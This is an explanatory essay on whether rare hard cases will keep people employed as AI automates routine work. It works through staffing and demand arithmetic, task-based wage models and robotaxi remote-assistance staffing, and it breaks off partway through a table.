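# Whether rare hard cases keep people employed as AI automates routine work

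## The claim that hard cases will keep people in work

Many economists, managers and AI researchers expect people to keep their jobs as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads, often because they think machines handle ordinary situations but fail on unusual ones. Software can approve an insurance claim for a cracked windscreen, for example, but it does badly with a claim for a fire in a flat that the owner had quietly sublet, so the insurer still needs a person to handle that claim. On this view, automation takes over the repetitive part of a job and leaves people the part that calls for judgment.

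Sceptics accept most of that description but conclude that if unusual situations are rare, a few people can deal with all of them. Those people may be in another office or country, and machines may learn to do their work too.

### The terms, in a claims office

A task is one kind of activity within a job. An insurance claims handler, for example, registers claims, checks that the policy covers the loss, estimates the cost of repair, looks for signs of fraud and explains decisions to customers. A case is one instance of a task, such as one claim to assess. A routine case is one that a machine can complete to an acceptable standard without a person. A hard case, also called an exception or edge case, is one that the machine gets wrong, declines or passes to a person. A case that is hard for the machine may be easy for a person, such as a claim form with messy handwriting that any adult could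 settle in a minute.

The office might see a claim involving a sublet flat once a year and one involving a stolen car with two registered owners once every three years. A long tail is many kinds of rare case that together make up a noticeable share of all cases. Suppose these rare cases account for 50 of the 1,000 weekly claims.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. If AI could do four of the handler's five tasks, the job's exposure is 80 percent. This figure does not predict job loss, and it can be much higher than the share of tasks AI is actually used for. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory had matched millions of conversations with the AI model Claude against 800 occupations. In computer and mathematical work, AI could in theory automate 94 percent of tasks but was handling about 33 percent.

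A worker has a comparative advantage in one of two tasks when doing it means giving up less of the other task than it would for someone else, even if the worker is worse at both. Suppose a machine can settle 600 routine claims an hour or 2 hard ones, and a person can settle 6 routine claims or 1 hard one. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to settle one hard claim, it could settle 300 routine ones, while the person could settle only 6. If machine time is scarce, the office should therefore give the hard claims to the person. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any particular wage, though. The person's hour replaces half an hour of machine time, and the office has no reason to pay more for it than that half-hour costs.

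The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 percent. If insurers sell 0.5 percent more policies when premiums fall by 1 percent, the elasticity is 0.5.

### Who makes the claim

Benjamin Shiller, an economist at Brandeis University, uses the term "weirdness premium" for the idea that the stranger a job is, the safer the worker. *In the AI economy, the ‘weirdness premium’ will set you apart* (Angelo and Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Shiller's argument that AI models learn well, but only from enormous numbers of examples. Shiller took Elon Musk's estimate that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, divided it by the 13,500 miles that a typical American drives in a year, and arrived at about 750,000 years of driving. A person gets a licence after a few hundred miles. Shiller argues that if something as common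 as driving takes that much data, machines will struggle to learn the work of an aviation accident analyst, where there are few examples. Shiller also says that self-driving cars being tested in Australia kept hitting kangaroos because no animal in their training data moved that way, whereas a human driver adapts without special training.

The comparison makes the machine look slightly worse than it is. A learner driver has already spent many years seeing and moving before the first lesson, and every car in the fleet benefits from the 10 billion miles at once. A rare occupation may also consist of common tasks. An accident analyst, for example, reads technical records and writes reports, and AI gets plenty of practice at both elsewhere.

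Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a different argument at a press briefing in May 2026. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that tenth grows to fill the working day and makes people ten times as productive. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Amodei was recalling arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, and leaned on two ideas. The first, Amdahl's law, comes from computer science: the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If a machine takes over a share $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times faster, the whole speeds up by

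$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If $p = 0.9$ and the machine is so fast that $p/s$ is negligible, the result is 10, which is Amodei's tenfold gain. The second idea is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines needed less of it. Likewise, cheaper legal work might bring in so many new clients that the profession grows.

Employment then depends on how much more people buy. Suppose labour is the only cost and the price falls to a tenth. If demand has a constant elasticity of 1, customers buy ten times as much and all the workers are still needed. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy about 3.2 times as much and only about a third of the workers are needed. A claims office would probably keep an even smaller share, because the number of claims depends far more on the number of fires and collisions than on the cost of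 handling claims.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, predicted that AI would take about 80 percent of call-centre volume and leave 20 percent to people, each of whom might also supervise five AIs. He chose call centres because their work is unusually easy to automate. The calls are short and similar, the work is purely digital, and the worker needs little beyond the customer and a database. If people keep a fifth of the volume even there, they should keep more in messier jobs. Karpathy also thinks that some firms that replace workers with AI will later rehire. He said he had no first-hand knowledge of what was happening to call-centre staff.

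In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that "AI can automate a task inside a job without automating the entire job" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*), and that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone must perform together. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, concludes from the book that the messiest jobs are more likely to survive than the hardest ones. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, finds a related belief among economists who think AI could create more work than it destroys, that many jobs will keep a "long tail of difficult to automate tasks" that holds up demand for labour.

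These arguments are strongest together. AI learns from examples, so it will go on failing where examples are few. An insurer cannot leave the owner of a burnt flat without an answer, so a person has to step in when the AI fails. As routine claims get cheaper to process, the insurer sells more policies, and more policies bring more odd claims. Claims handlers no longer have to process routine claims for broken windscreens, so they spend their days on the claims where a good decision is worth most.

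### The case against

Tawil's counterexample is the supermarket checkout. When a store replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one employee who oversees them, output per worker rises but three people lose their jobs. The overseer does what the optimists describe, handling the cases the kiosks can't. Much the same could happen to professionals. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a response to Amodei's remark, the University of Toronto economist Gans points out that lawyers who lose 90 percent of their work to AI might have less to do, in which case firms would need fewer of them.

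The work left to people may also prove temporary. Patel, who said he was speculating, suggested to Karpathy that a worker who supplies the last 1 percent of a job becomes very valuable because everything else waits on that worker. Pay might then climb until machines can do 99 percent of the job, and collapse once they can do the last 1 percent too. If so, a rising salary could be a sign that a job is near its end, contrary to the usual reading of high wages.

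Amodei has voiced both sides. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. A year later he attached two caveats to the hopeful version: AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which strains the economy's ability to adjust, and firms can choose to do the same work with fewer people instead of doing more. Lichtenberg adds that a growing market for legal services helps law-firm partners more than junior associates who have lost their document review work, and cites bank tellers, whose numbers held up after cash machines arrived but fell later.

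Employment figures do not yet settle whether hard cases will keep people in work. Fortune (2026) reported in July that McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has argued that AI has caused no material rise in US unemployment. That counts against forecasts of the fastest job losses. It is weaker evidence about the hard-case argument, because AI is used for far less work than it could do, so few occupations have reached the point where only the hard cases remain.

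### From written rules to examples

The idea that machines take the predictable work and people keep the rest is much older than current AI. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) gave it its standard economic form in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. For nonroutine tasks, they quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell." For example, a driver cannot put the skill of driving into words. Autor later called this Polanyi's paradox.

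Their model has a single production function:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ and $L_N$ are routine and nonroutine labour, $C$ is computer capital, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much nonroutine work contributes to output. Because computers and routine workers are perfect substitutes in the model, the routine wage falls one for one with the price of computers. As computers get cheaper, firms use more routine input, which makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive. A 1 percent fall in the price of computers raises the nonroutine wage, relative to the routine one, by $1/\beta$ percent, and workers move from routine to nonroutine work.

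Autor and colleagues tested this with the US Labor Department's ratings of what each occupation involved from 1960 to 1998. They scored each kind of task in centiles of its 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998, nonroutine interactive work, such as managing people, rose by 11.5 centiles and nonroutine analytic work by 6.8, while routine cognitive work fell by 8.7. Industries with more routine work in 1960 later used computers more, although routine work explained only about a tenth of the variation between industries. Because the results describe the mix of tasks only among people who had jobs, they do not show that displaced workers found nonroutine ones.

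The three economists' examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, both of which machines now do. In a footnote they mentioned neural networks, programs that find patterns in data, and judged that these had so far played little part in computerisation. Neural networks removed the need to write down the rules. A programmer supplies examples, and the network adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match them.

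This moved the boundary in two ways. Whether a machine can do something now depends less on whether anyone can state the rules and more on whether the machine has been trained on enough similar examples, which is why Shiller's argument is about data. The boundary also now runs through individual tasks, so one task can contain both routine and hard cases. The 2003 scheme classed assessing damage as a whole as either routine or nonroutine, but a system that learns from examples may assess the windscreen perfectly and the sublet flat badly.

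### A leftover task and a leftover case

Automation can therefore leave two kinds of work for people. Suppose the claims office automates everything except the telephone call in which a handler explains the decision. Each of the 1,000 weekly claims still needs a six-minute call, which adds up to 100 hours of work. The call is a leftover task, meaning one that every unit of output requires. Suppose instead that software handles 950 claims from start to finish, including the calls, and passes the other 50 to handlers, who spend two hours on each. That also takes 100 hours, but the handlers are working on leftover cases, which arise only now and then.

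The payroll is the same, but the workers' position is very different. The office cannot close any claims if the callers stay at home, but it still pays 950 customers on time if only the specialists do. A gifted caller improves the service on every claim, while a gifted specialist improves it on one in twenty. When the software's failures on odd claims halve, the specialists immediately lose 50 hours of work, while the callers lose none until a machine can make the call. The insurer can also get rid of hard cases by refusing to cover sublet flats.

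The model of Autor and colleagues describes a leftover task that all output depends on, so output is zero when $L_N$ is zero. Amdahl's law, in the form Amodei used, likewise assumes that the slow tenth is part of every unit of work. Karpathy's 20 percent of calls and the kangaroo are leftover cases, which make up only some units of work. Reassurance about jobs based on leftover tasks does not extend to leftover cases without further argument.

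If the software does not flag the 50 claims it will get wrong, someone has to check all 1,000, which turns the leftover cases into a leftover task. Tawil argues that a model may be right 99 percent of the time and still, in many settings, leave people to check all of its work. Patel's example was the safety operator in the front of early driverless taxis, who had to be there on every journey even though emergencies were rare. Once a company trusts the car to stop safely and call for help, the operator can leave the car, and people are again needed only for occasional cases.

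### What the claim depends on

Gans proposes six questions to ask about any occupation: which tasks are exposed, what expertise remains, whether freed attention improves quality, whether firms will redraw the job, how elastic demand is, and what the available data miss. They fit leftover tasks well. With leftover cases in the picture as well, the claim that hard cases keep people in work turns on these questions:

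- How many hours do the hard cases take, and does their number grow as the service gets cheaper?
- Does the remaining work call for more expertise than the old job or less? Gans notes that when software takes a clerk's routine bookkeeping, fewer people may qualify for what is left, so pay can rise while employment falls.
- Does one bad step ruin the whole product, so that a person's care on the remaining steps is worth more once machines do the others well?
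- Can anyone tell a hard case from a routine one early enough to send it elsewhere? Radiology, where demand for staff has grown since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton forecast in 2016 that machines would overtake them, is the favourite example of work that resists such sorting.
- Can a firm reorganise the work so that the hard cases stop arising, or stop needing a person?
- Do people stay good at hard cases after machines have taken the routine ones on which they learned?
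- How quickly do machines learn the rare cases? Karpathy speaks of a "march of nines", in which each step from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent reliability takes about as much work as the one before. If that is right, hard cases could employ people for a long time in work where mistakes are dangerous, and for a much shorter time where 99 percent is good enough.

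## How many people the hard cases need

Hard cases keep people employed only for the hours they take. The claims office's 50 hard claims take 100 hours a week, or two hours each. If handlers used to spend an average of 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 claims, the office needed 500 hours a week. The hard claims, a twentieth of the total, would then still need a fifth of the old hours, because each takes four times as long as the average claim did.

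### The hours left after automation

If people also check some of the software's work, those hours count too. Labour after automation, relative to before, is

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = G\,\bigl[\,hk + (1-h)\,c\,\bigr]$$

Here $G$ is the factor by which the number of cases grows, $h$ is the share of cases that are hard, and $k$ is how long a hard case takes relative to the average case before automation. $c$ is the time a person still spends on each routine case, measured on the same scale. In the claims office $h = 0.05$, $k = 4$ and $c = 0$, so the bracket equals 0.2 and the office would need five times as many claims to keep every job.

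The required growth in volume depends heavily on $h$. If 10 percent of claims are hard, volume has to grow 2.5-fold. If 1 percent are hard, it has to grow 25-fold. The time each hard claim takes matters just as much, and it is easy to get wrong. If 5 percent of claims are hard and each takes four times as long as a *routine* claim, instead of four times the average, they make up about 17 percent of the old hours instead of 20 percent. Automation can also change how long hard claims take. A handler might settle the claim for the burnt flat in one hour if software has already gathered the lease, the fire report and the policy wording. Halving the time spent on hard claims in this way would cut as many jobs as halving their number. Handlers with no routine claims waiting might instead take longer over each hard one, which would keep more people employed.

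### How much more customers must buy

If labour is the only cost and the price falls as far as the cost does, the price drops to a fifth. At an elasticity of 1, customers then buy five times as much and the office keeps every job, as with Amodei's tenfold gain. At an elasticity of 1.5, the office would more than double its staff.

Labour is seldom the only cost, however. If it is half the cost, cutting it to a fifth brings the price down only to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Customers would then have to buy five times as much in response to a 40 percent price cut, and the elasticity would have to be

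$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 5}{\ln (1/0.6)} \approx 3.15$$

With an elasticity of 1, sales would grow by two-thirds and only a third of the jobs would remain.

The required elasticity rises as automation goes further, because the hours per case keep shrinking while the price can't fall below the half of the cost that isn't labour. If hard cases left 5 percent of the old hours instead of 20, the elasticity would have to be about 4.65. If running the software costs a tenth of what the whole service used to cost, the price in the original example falls to 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the required elasticity rises from 3.15 to about 4.5. If the firm keeps the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall and there is no growth from this source.

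A single firm might well see an elasticity above 3, because it can take customers from its rivals, but this protects its own staff at the expense of its rivals' staff. For an occupation to keep its numbers, the entire market has to grow, and it is much harder to believe that people would buy five times as much insurance, or file five times as many claims, because of a 40 percent discount.

### What checking adds

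In the example so far, no one checks the 950 claims the software settles. If a handler spent three minutes on each, a tenth of the old average, that would add 47.5 hours a week and raise the remaining work from 20 percent of the old total to 29.5 percent. If each check took a little over six minutes, checking would take as many hours as all the hard claims.

| Time spent checking each routine claim | Share of old hours left, per claim | Growth in volume that keeps every job | Elasticity that keeps every job, if labour is half the cost | Jobs kept at an elasticity of 1, if labour is half the cost |
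|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5.0-fold | 3.15 | 33% |
| 3 minutes | 29.5% | 3.4-fold | 2.81 | 46% |
| 7.5 minutes | 44% | 2.3-fold | 2.50 | 61% |
| 15 minutes | 67.5% | 1.5-fold | 2.22 | 81% |

Checking therefore saves many jobs and makes them less dependent on how often the software fails. If the share of hard claims falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the remaining hours halve without checking but fall by only a third with three-minute checks, from 29.5 percent of the old total to just under 20 percent.

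But these jobs last only as long as the firm thinks it has to check everything. An insurer that trusts its software enough to check only one routine claim in ten can immediately cut the 47.5 hours to fewer than five, without any improvement in the software. An employee who mostly checks claims is therefore at risk from a change of policy, while the main risk to someone who handles the hard claims is better software.

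### Sharing the hard cases

If the work can wait, an employer can calculate how many people it needs from the total hours the work takes. A claims handler who receives twelve unusual claims on Monday can finish them on Thursday. But a passenger in a stopped car needs help right away. Urgent requests like this bunch together at random, so the employer needs more people on duty than the average workload would suggest.

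Suppose a site receives twelve requests an hour and each takes five minutes. That is exactly one person's work, but a single person would fall hopelessly behind, since any time lost in a quiet spell is gone for good and every busy spell adds to the queue. The square-root staffing rule, a standard approximation in the study of queues, gives the number of people to have on duty:

$$N = R + \beta\sqrt{R}$$

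$R$ is the workload, measured as the average number of people it would keep busy, and $\beta$ is a margin factor that the employer sets higher if customers must not wait. The formula uses a square root because, when requests arrive independently, the workload typically varies by about $\sqrt{R}$ around its average of $R$. A workload a hundred times larger therefore varies by only ten times as much.

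If ten sites each have one person's workload and the margin factor is 1.5, each site needs $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$ people, which rounds up to three, so the ten sites need 30 in total. If one shared group serves all ten, the workload is 10 and the group needs $10 + 1.5\sqrt{10} \approx 14.7$, or 15 people. The share of requests that have to wait is almost the same, about 9 percent at a separate site and about 10 percent in the shared group, by the formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges.

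Pooling therefore halves the number of jobs, even though the software has not improved and there are as many hard cases as before. It does this by cutting idle time. Staff are busy a third of the time at the separate sites and two-thirds of the time in the shared group. A group serving a hundred such sites would need 115 people and keep them busy 87 percent of the time. Most of the saving comes from joining the smallest sites. This threatens the jobs of people who handle exceptions in small branches, because much of their work is being there in case something happens.

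Pooling works only if people can do the work remotely, anyone in the group can take any request, and requests arrive independently of one another. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, meet the first two conditions fairly well but have twice publicly failed to meet the third.

### Robotaxis and their remote helpers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote assistance agents who answer requests from its cars. An agent might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around a parked lorry. The car drives itself and can reject the suggestion. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. The fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

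That works out at about 43 vehicles per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 rides, including the time agents spend waiting. The cars drove roughly ten miles per ride, including empty stretches between passengers. At an average of 15 to 20 miles an hour, a human driver would have needed 30 to 40 minutes, so remote assistance takes about 4 to 6 percent of the labour that driving did. Remote assistance would occupy as many people as driving did only if the number of rides in the whole market grew 17- to 23-fold. Waymo's own growth doesn't show how much the market is growing, because many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a driver.

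More people are employed than are on duty at any one time. Filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about four people working 40 hours each, so 70 posts require roughly 300 employees, or one for every ten cars. A taxi that runs day and night also needs several drivers, so the comparison with driving barely changes.

Waymo also pools its agents, as the staffing rule recommends. McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Senator Edward Markey that a session typically lasts seconds, after which the agent returns to a "work assignment pool" and takes the next request from any vehicle. If one centre has an outage, another takes over its work. With a margin factor of 1.5, a pool of 70 could handle enough work to keep between 58 and 59 people constantly busy. If Waymo had split the same workload evenly among separate teams for the six cities it then served, each team would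 have needed 15 people, for a total of 90. The pool isn't perfectly shared, since agents may answer only the kinds of request they are certified to handle, and the most serious incidents go to a separate Event Response Team.

Not every request is a hard case. McNamara wrote that a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Some of the 1.8 minutes is therefore closer to checking than to helping a stuck car. Separating the two would require knowing how often the agents' advice changes what the car does, which the companies will not release. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies Markey asked in February 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator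 to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The staffing figure sets only a loose upper limit on how often agents help. If a session takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 1.8 minutes would allow three or four sessions on every ride, but it would also fit one session every ten rides, with agents waiting most of the time.

Fleets have grown since then. By June 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week with 3,500 vehicles, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). If it still had 70 agents on duty, there would have been one for every 50 vehicles and about 1.4 minutes of agent time per ride. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September Waymo ran a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas, and that it does not publish exact fleet sizes.

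McNamara wrote that improvements to the software had materially reduced the rate of requests per mile and that staffing would change accordingly. In the formula, $h$ falls while $G$ rises. If miles double while the rate of requests halves, the company needs no new agents. Expansion has the opposite effect on the rate, because new places present unfamiliar situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep running into situations for which they have no script as Waymo moves into more cities. The company's statement suggests that software improvements have outweighed the effect of expansion so far, but it published no figures to check this against.

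#### Ratios in China

Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to a newsletter quoted by Human Progress. The newsletter attributes the rule to worries about safety and job losses among taxi drivers. That is about 33 operators per hundred cars, far more than Waymo uses, and the rule set this number regardless of how many operators the cars needed. After regulators relaxed the rule, the Chinese company Pony.ai reported one operator per 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year.

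These ratios aren't directly comparable. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, has used remote drivers in a support centre in Wuhan, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A remote driver has to give one car full attention for as long as the problem lasts, whereas Waymo's agents answer a question and move on. Baidu's hard cases therefore have a larger $k$ in the formula, and it would need more people to handle problems arising at the same rate.

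Tiancheng Lou, Pony.ai's chief technology officer, has since given a broader figure. He told investors in the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that it needs three people per 100 robotaxis for daily operations, whereas 100 traditional taxis need 100 drivers. Lou was comparing these staff with drivers who clean, charge and maintain their taxis each day, so the three may not include remote assistants. He also had reason to give investors a flattering count. Pony.ai (2026) reported a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, which would need about 83 people at that ratio.

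#### The people the count leaves out

Remote agents are only part of the labour a driverless fleet needs. McNamara called them a relatively small portion of the staff supporting Waymo's vehicles, and listed mechanics, electricians, security guards, depot managers, specialists who prepare cars for passengers, and professional drivers who test the technology. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a Waymo depot worker describes things passengers leave on the back seat, including human faeces.

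Much of this work is a leftover task, because every car needs charging and cleaning however well it drives. Taxi drivers used to do it between fares, and it became a separate job only when the driver was gone. The full ratio of workers to cars is therefore higher than one agent per 43 vehicles, and a fair estimate of jobs lost has to subtract all these workers from the number of drivers replaced. Waymo reports only "hundreds" of job opportunities in the cities it serves, which is too vague for that estimate.

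Other people deal with hard cases on the road. Pony.ai's ground support teams reach a car in trouble within minutes, Lou said in the company's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Pooling helps these crews much less, since jobs like changing a tyre have to be done on the spot. Each city needs enough crew members nearby, including the large margin of spare staff that small groups require. Engineers also work on hard cases. Lou told investors that entering a new city used to take dozens of engineers, who went through local driving problems by hand, and that with an automated system it now takes only a few.

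The remote part of the work can be done anywhere with a good connection. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, but the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, police and towing, is entirely in the United States. The median one-way delay between a car and an agent is 250 milliseconds for agents overseas and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States, a difference that matters little for advice the car can decline. So the people employed to handle hard cases may not be the drivers who lost their jobs, or live in the same country, which can affect pay as well as the number of jobs. Some drivers do move into remote work. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, has retrained some of its existing staff, including former commercial drivers, as remote specialists.

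A remote agent who sees a situation on a screen for only a few seconds can misjudge it. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a stopped school bus with its stop sign extended. A rule requiring agents to hold an American licence, or to watch each car for longer, would raise the number of people needed.

### When the hard cases arrive together

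The square root in the staffing rule depends on requests being independent. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went out along major roads. Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped short of the dark junctions and others stopped in the middle of them. One resident counted five at a single junction. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

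Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days later, explained that a car may still request confirmation before crossing. One such request is trivial, but that Saturday many came at once. The backlog delayed answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

The total amount of work may not have been large. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had produced a request that took an agent 30 seconds, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, which a pool the size of the one Waymo described two months later could finish in less than an hour. This estimate leaves out the cars that got stuck, but it suggests that the problem was mostly that requests arrived close together.

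For example, if a power cut triples the requests to the shared group of 15 people, whose usual workload is 10, then 30 hours of work arrive every hour and the group completes 15. After two hours, the backlog is 30 hours of work. When the power returns, the group has five people to spare, who need six hours to clear the backlog if every request still needs an answer. To answer promptly during the power cut, the group would have needed 39 people, 24 more than on an ordinary day.

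Joining more sites in the same city would not help, because they would all be short of staff at once. The margin of spare staff then has to grow in proportion to the workload instead of its square root. Joining sites in other cities does help if the problem is local. This is a reason to pool staff very widely, and to hire agents in Manila as much as in Michigan.

Delays can also create new requests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the industry lacks adequate systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, and that this can make delays spiral. Smith admitted to speculating about the cause that weekend, but pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, an agent who takes requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that can't move until another one does. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie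 Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Robotaxis can also fail together without an outside event like the power cut, because every vehicle in a fleet runs much the same software. Human taxi drivers make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The city had over 1,000 of the cars, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, and the police blamed a suspected system failure. One passenger needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative, according to Information Age (2026). City News Service's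 *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes another passenger's video of the car's help line hanging up on repeated calls. Wang (2026) argues in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that such failures may trouble operators more than isolated accidents do.

Companies can keep spare staff on duty, as a city keeps firefighters, and pay them to wait. They can withdraw the service early, as Koopman advised, and lose the fares. They can also design the machine so that its requests for help are less urgent. Aurora's trucks pull off the motorway if no specialist answers. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over, and Yu Fei, a remote assistant, spent several hours checking them and phoning the passengers inside. In KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Yu described the work as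 tense and incredibly busy, but cars parked at the roadside can wait longer for help than cars stopped in a junction.

Some of the work also falls on people the company does not employ. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at jammed junctions, and Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising automated vehicles. Companies' ratios of agents to cars do not include these responders' hours.

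Waymo responded to the blackout mostly by changing its software. The company said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that it was now sending the whole fleet an update with information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. Its immediate steps also included revised emergency plans and more training for first responders, but no additional agents. That choice makes economic sense, because twenty-four spare people must be paid every hour of the year, while an update reaches every car at once and prevents the requests that would have piled up. Companies thus have most reason to engineer away the events that most justify a reserve of staff, and few people are likely to earn a living by standing by for them unless a regulator insists on a fixed staffing ratio, as China's once did.

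## What the remaining work pays

When a claims office needs only a fifth of its old hours, its remaining handlers could earn twice as much as before if few people can do what the software can't, or half as much if almost anyone can. Economists usually study pay with models that divide tasks between people and machines, and hard cases fit these models imperfectly.

### Tasks in order of human advantage

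Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, place the tasks that go into a product on a line, ordered by how good people are at them compared with machines. The line runs from $N-1$ to $N$, so its length is always 1. Machines can do every task up to a threshold $I$ more cheaply than people, so firms use machines below the threshold and people above it. In insurance, registering a claim might be near the bottom of the line, while explaining a refusal to a family whose flat has burnt down might be near the top.

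Automation raises $I$, so people lose tasks to machines and a smaller share of income goes to wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But automation also makes the product cheaper to make, so firms make more of it and need more of the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New technology can also add tasks at the upper end of the line, such as programming and computer security, which raises $N$ and gives people more to do (the reinstatement effect).

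In the simplest version of the model, every task receives a fixed share of spending, whatever it costs. Labour's share of income, $s_L$, then equals the share of tasks that people do, $N - I$. The average wage is

$$W = s_L \times \frac{Y}{L}$$

where $Y/L$ is output per worker. If people's share of the tasks falls from 50 to 10 percent, wages take a fifth as much of each unit of output as before, so the wage rises only if output per worker grows more than fivefold. If output per worker triples, the wage falls by 40 percent. If it grows tenfold, as in Amodei's example, the wage doubles.

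Whether output can grow that much depends on how much the machines save and how many of them firms can get. Suppose workers are equally good at every task, and machines are equally good at every task they can do. If the number of machines is fixed, this shift from 50 to 10 percent raises the wage only if a machine could do the newly automated tasks for less than about 1/140 of what a worker costs, because firms must spread the same machines over many more tasks. If firms can buy any number of machines at a constant price, a saving of just 10 percent on those tasks eventually raises the wage by about half. But that requires firms to buy enough machines to raise output per worker more than sevenfold, which could take a long time.

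Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that "so-so technologies", which replace people but save little, are a greater danger to workers than brilliant machines. Their example is automated customer service, which took over work from human agents but gives poor service. A claims system that returns many cases to staff, or needs someone to check its work, could easily be a so-so technology.

The two economists applied the model to American data and estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement grew to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement shrank to 0.35 percent. They did not observe tasks directly, but attributed to automation any fall in labour's share of an industry's income that changes in wages and machine costs could not explain. The estimate therefore also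 includes the effects of other causes, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher prices or pay lower wages.

New tasks tend to pay well because, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, they call for expertise that few people have yet. But most hard cases aren't new. Claims handlers, for example, dealt with sublet flats before the software arrived, so the premium for new work is no reason to expect higher pay for handling such cases.

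### When spending shifts to the scarce tasks

The fixed spending shares in the simplest version are a special case. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and the simplest version sets it to 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes. An insurer can't make up for a missing fraud check by registering claims more quickly, for example. As machines make their own tasks cheaper, more of the spending then goes to the tasks that people do. Labour's share becomes

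$$s_L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\,\rho^{\,1-\sigma}}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for differences in productivity, and $\rho$ is the cost of machine work relative to human work. With $\Gamma = 0.1$ and machine work at a hundredth of the cost of human work, labour's share depends on $\sigma$ as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Labour's share of income | Growth in output per worker that keeps wages level, from a 50 percent share |
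|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | none |
| 0.8 | 22% | 2.3-fold |
| 1 | 10% | 5-fold |
| 1.5 | 1% | 45-fold |

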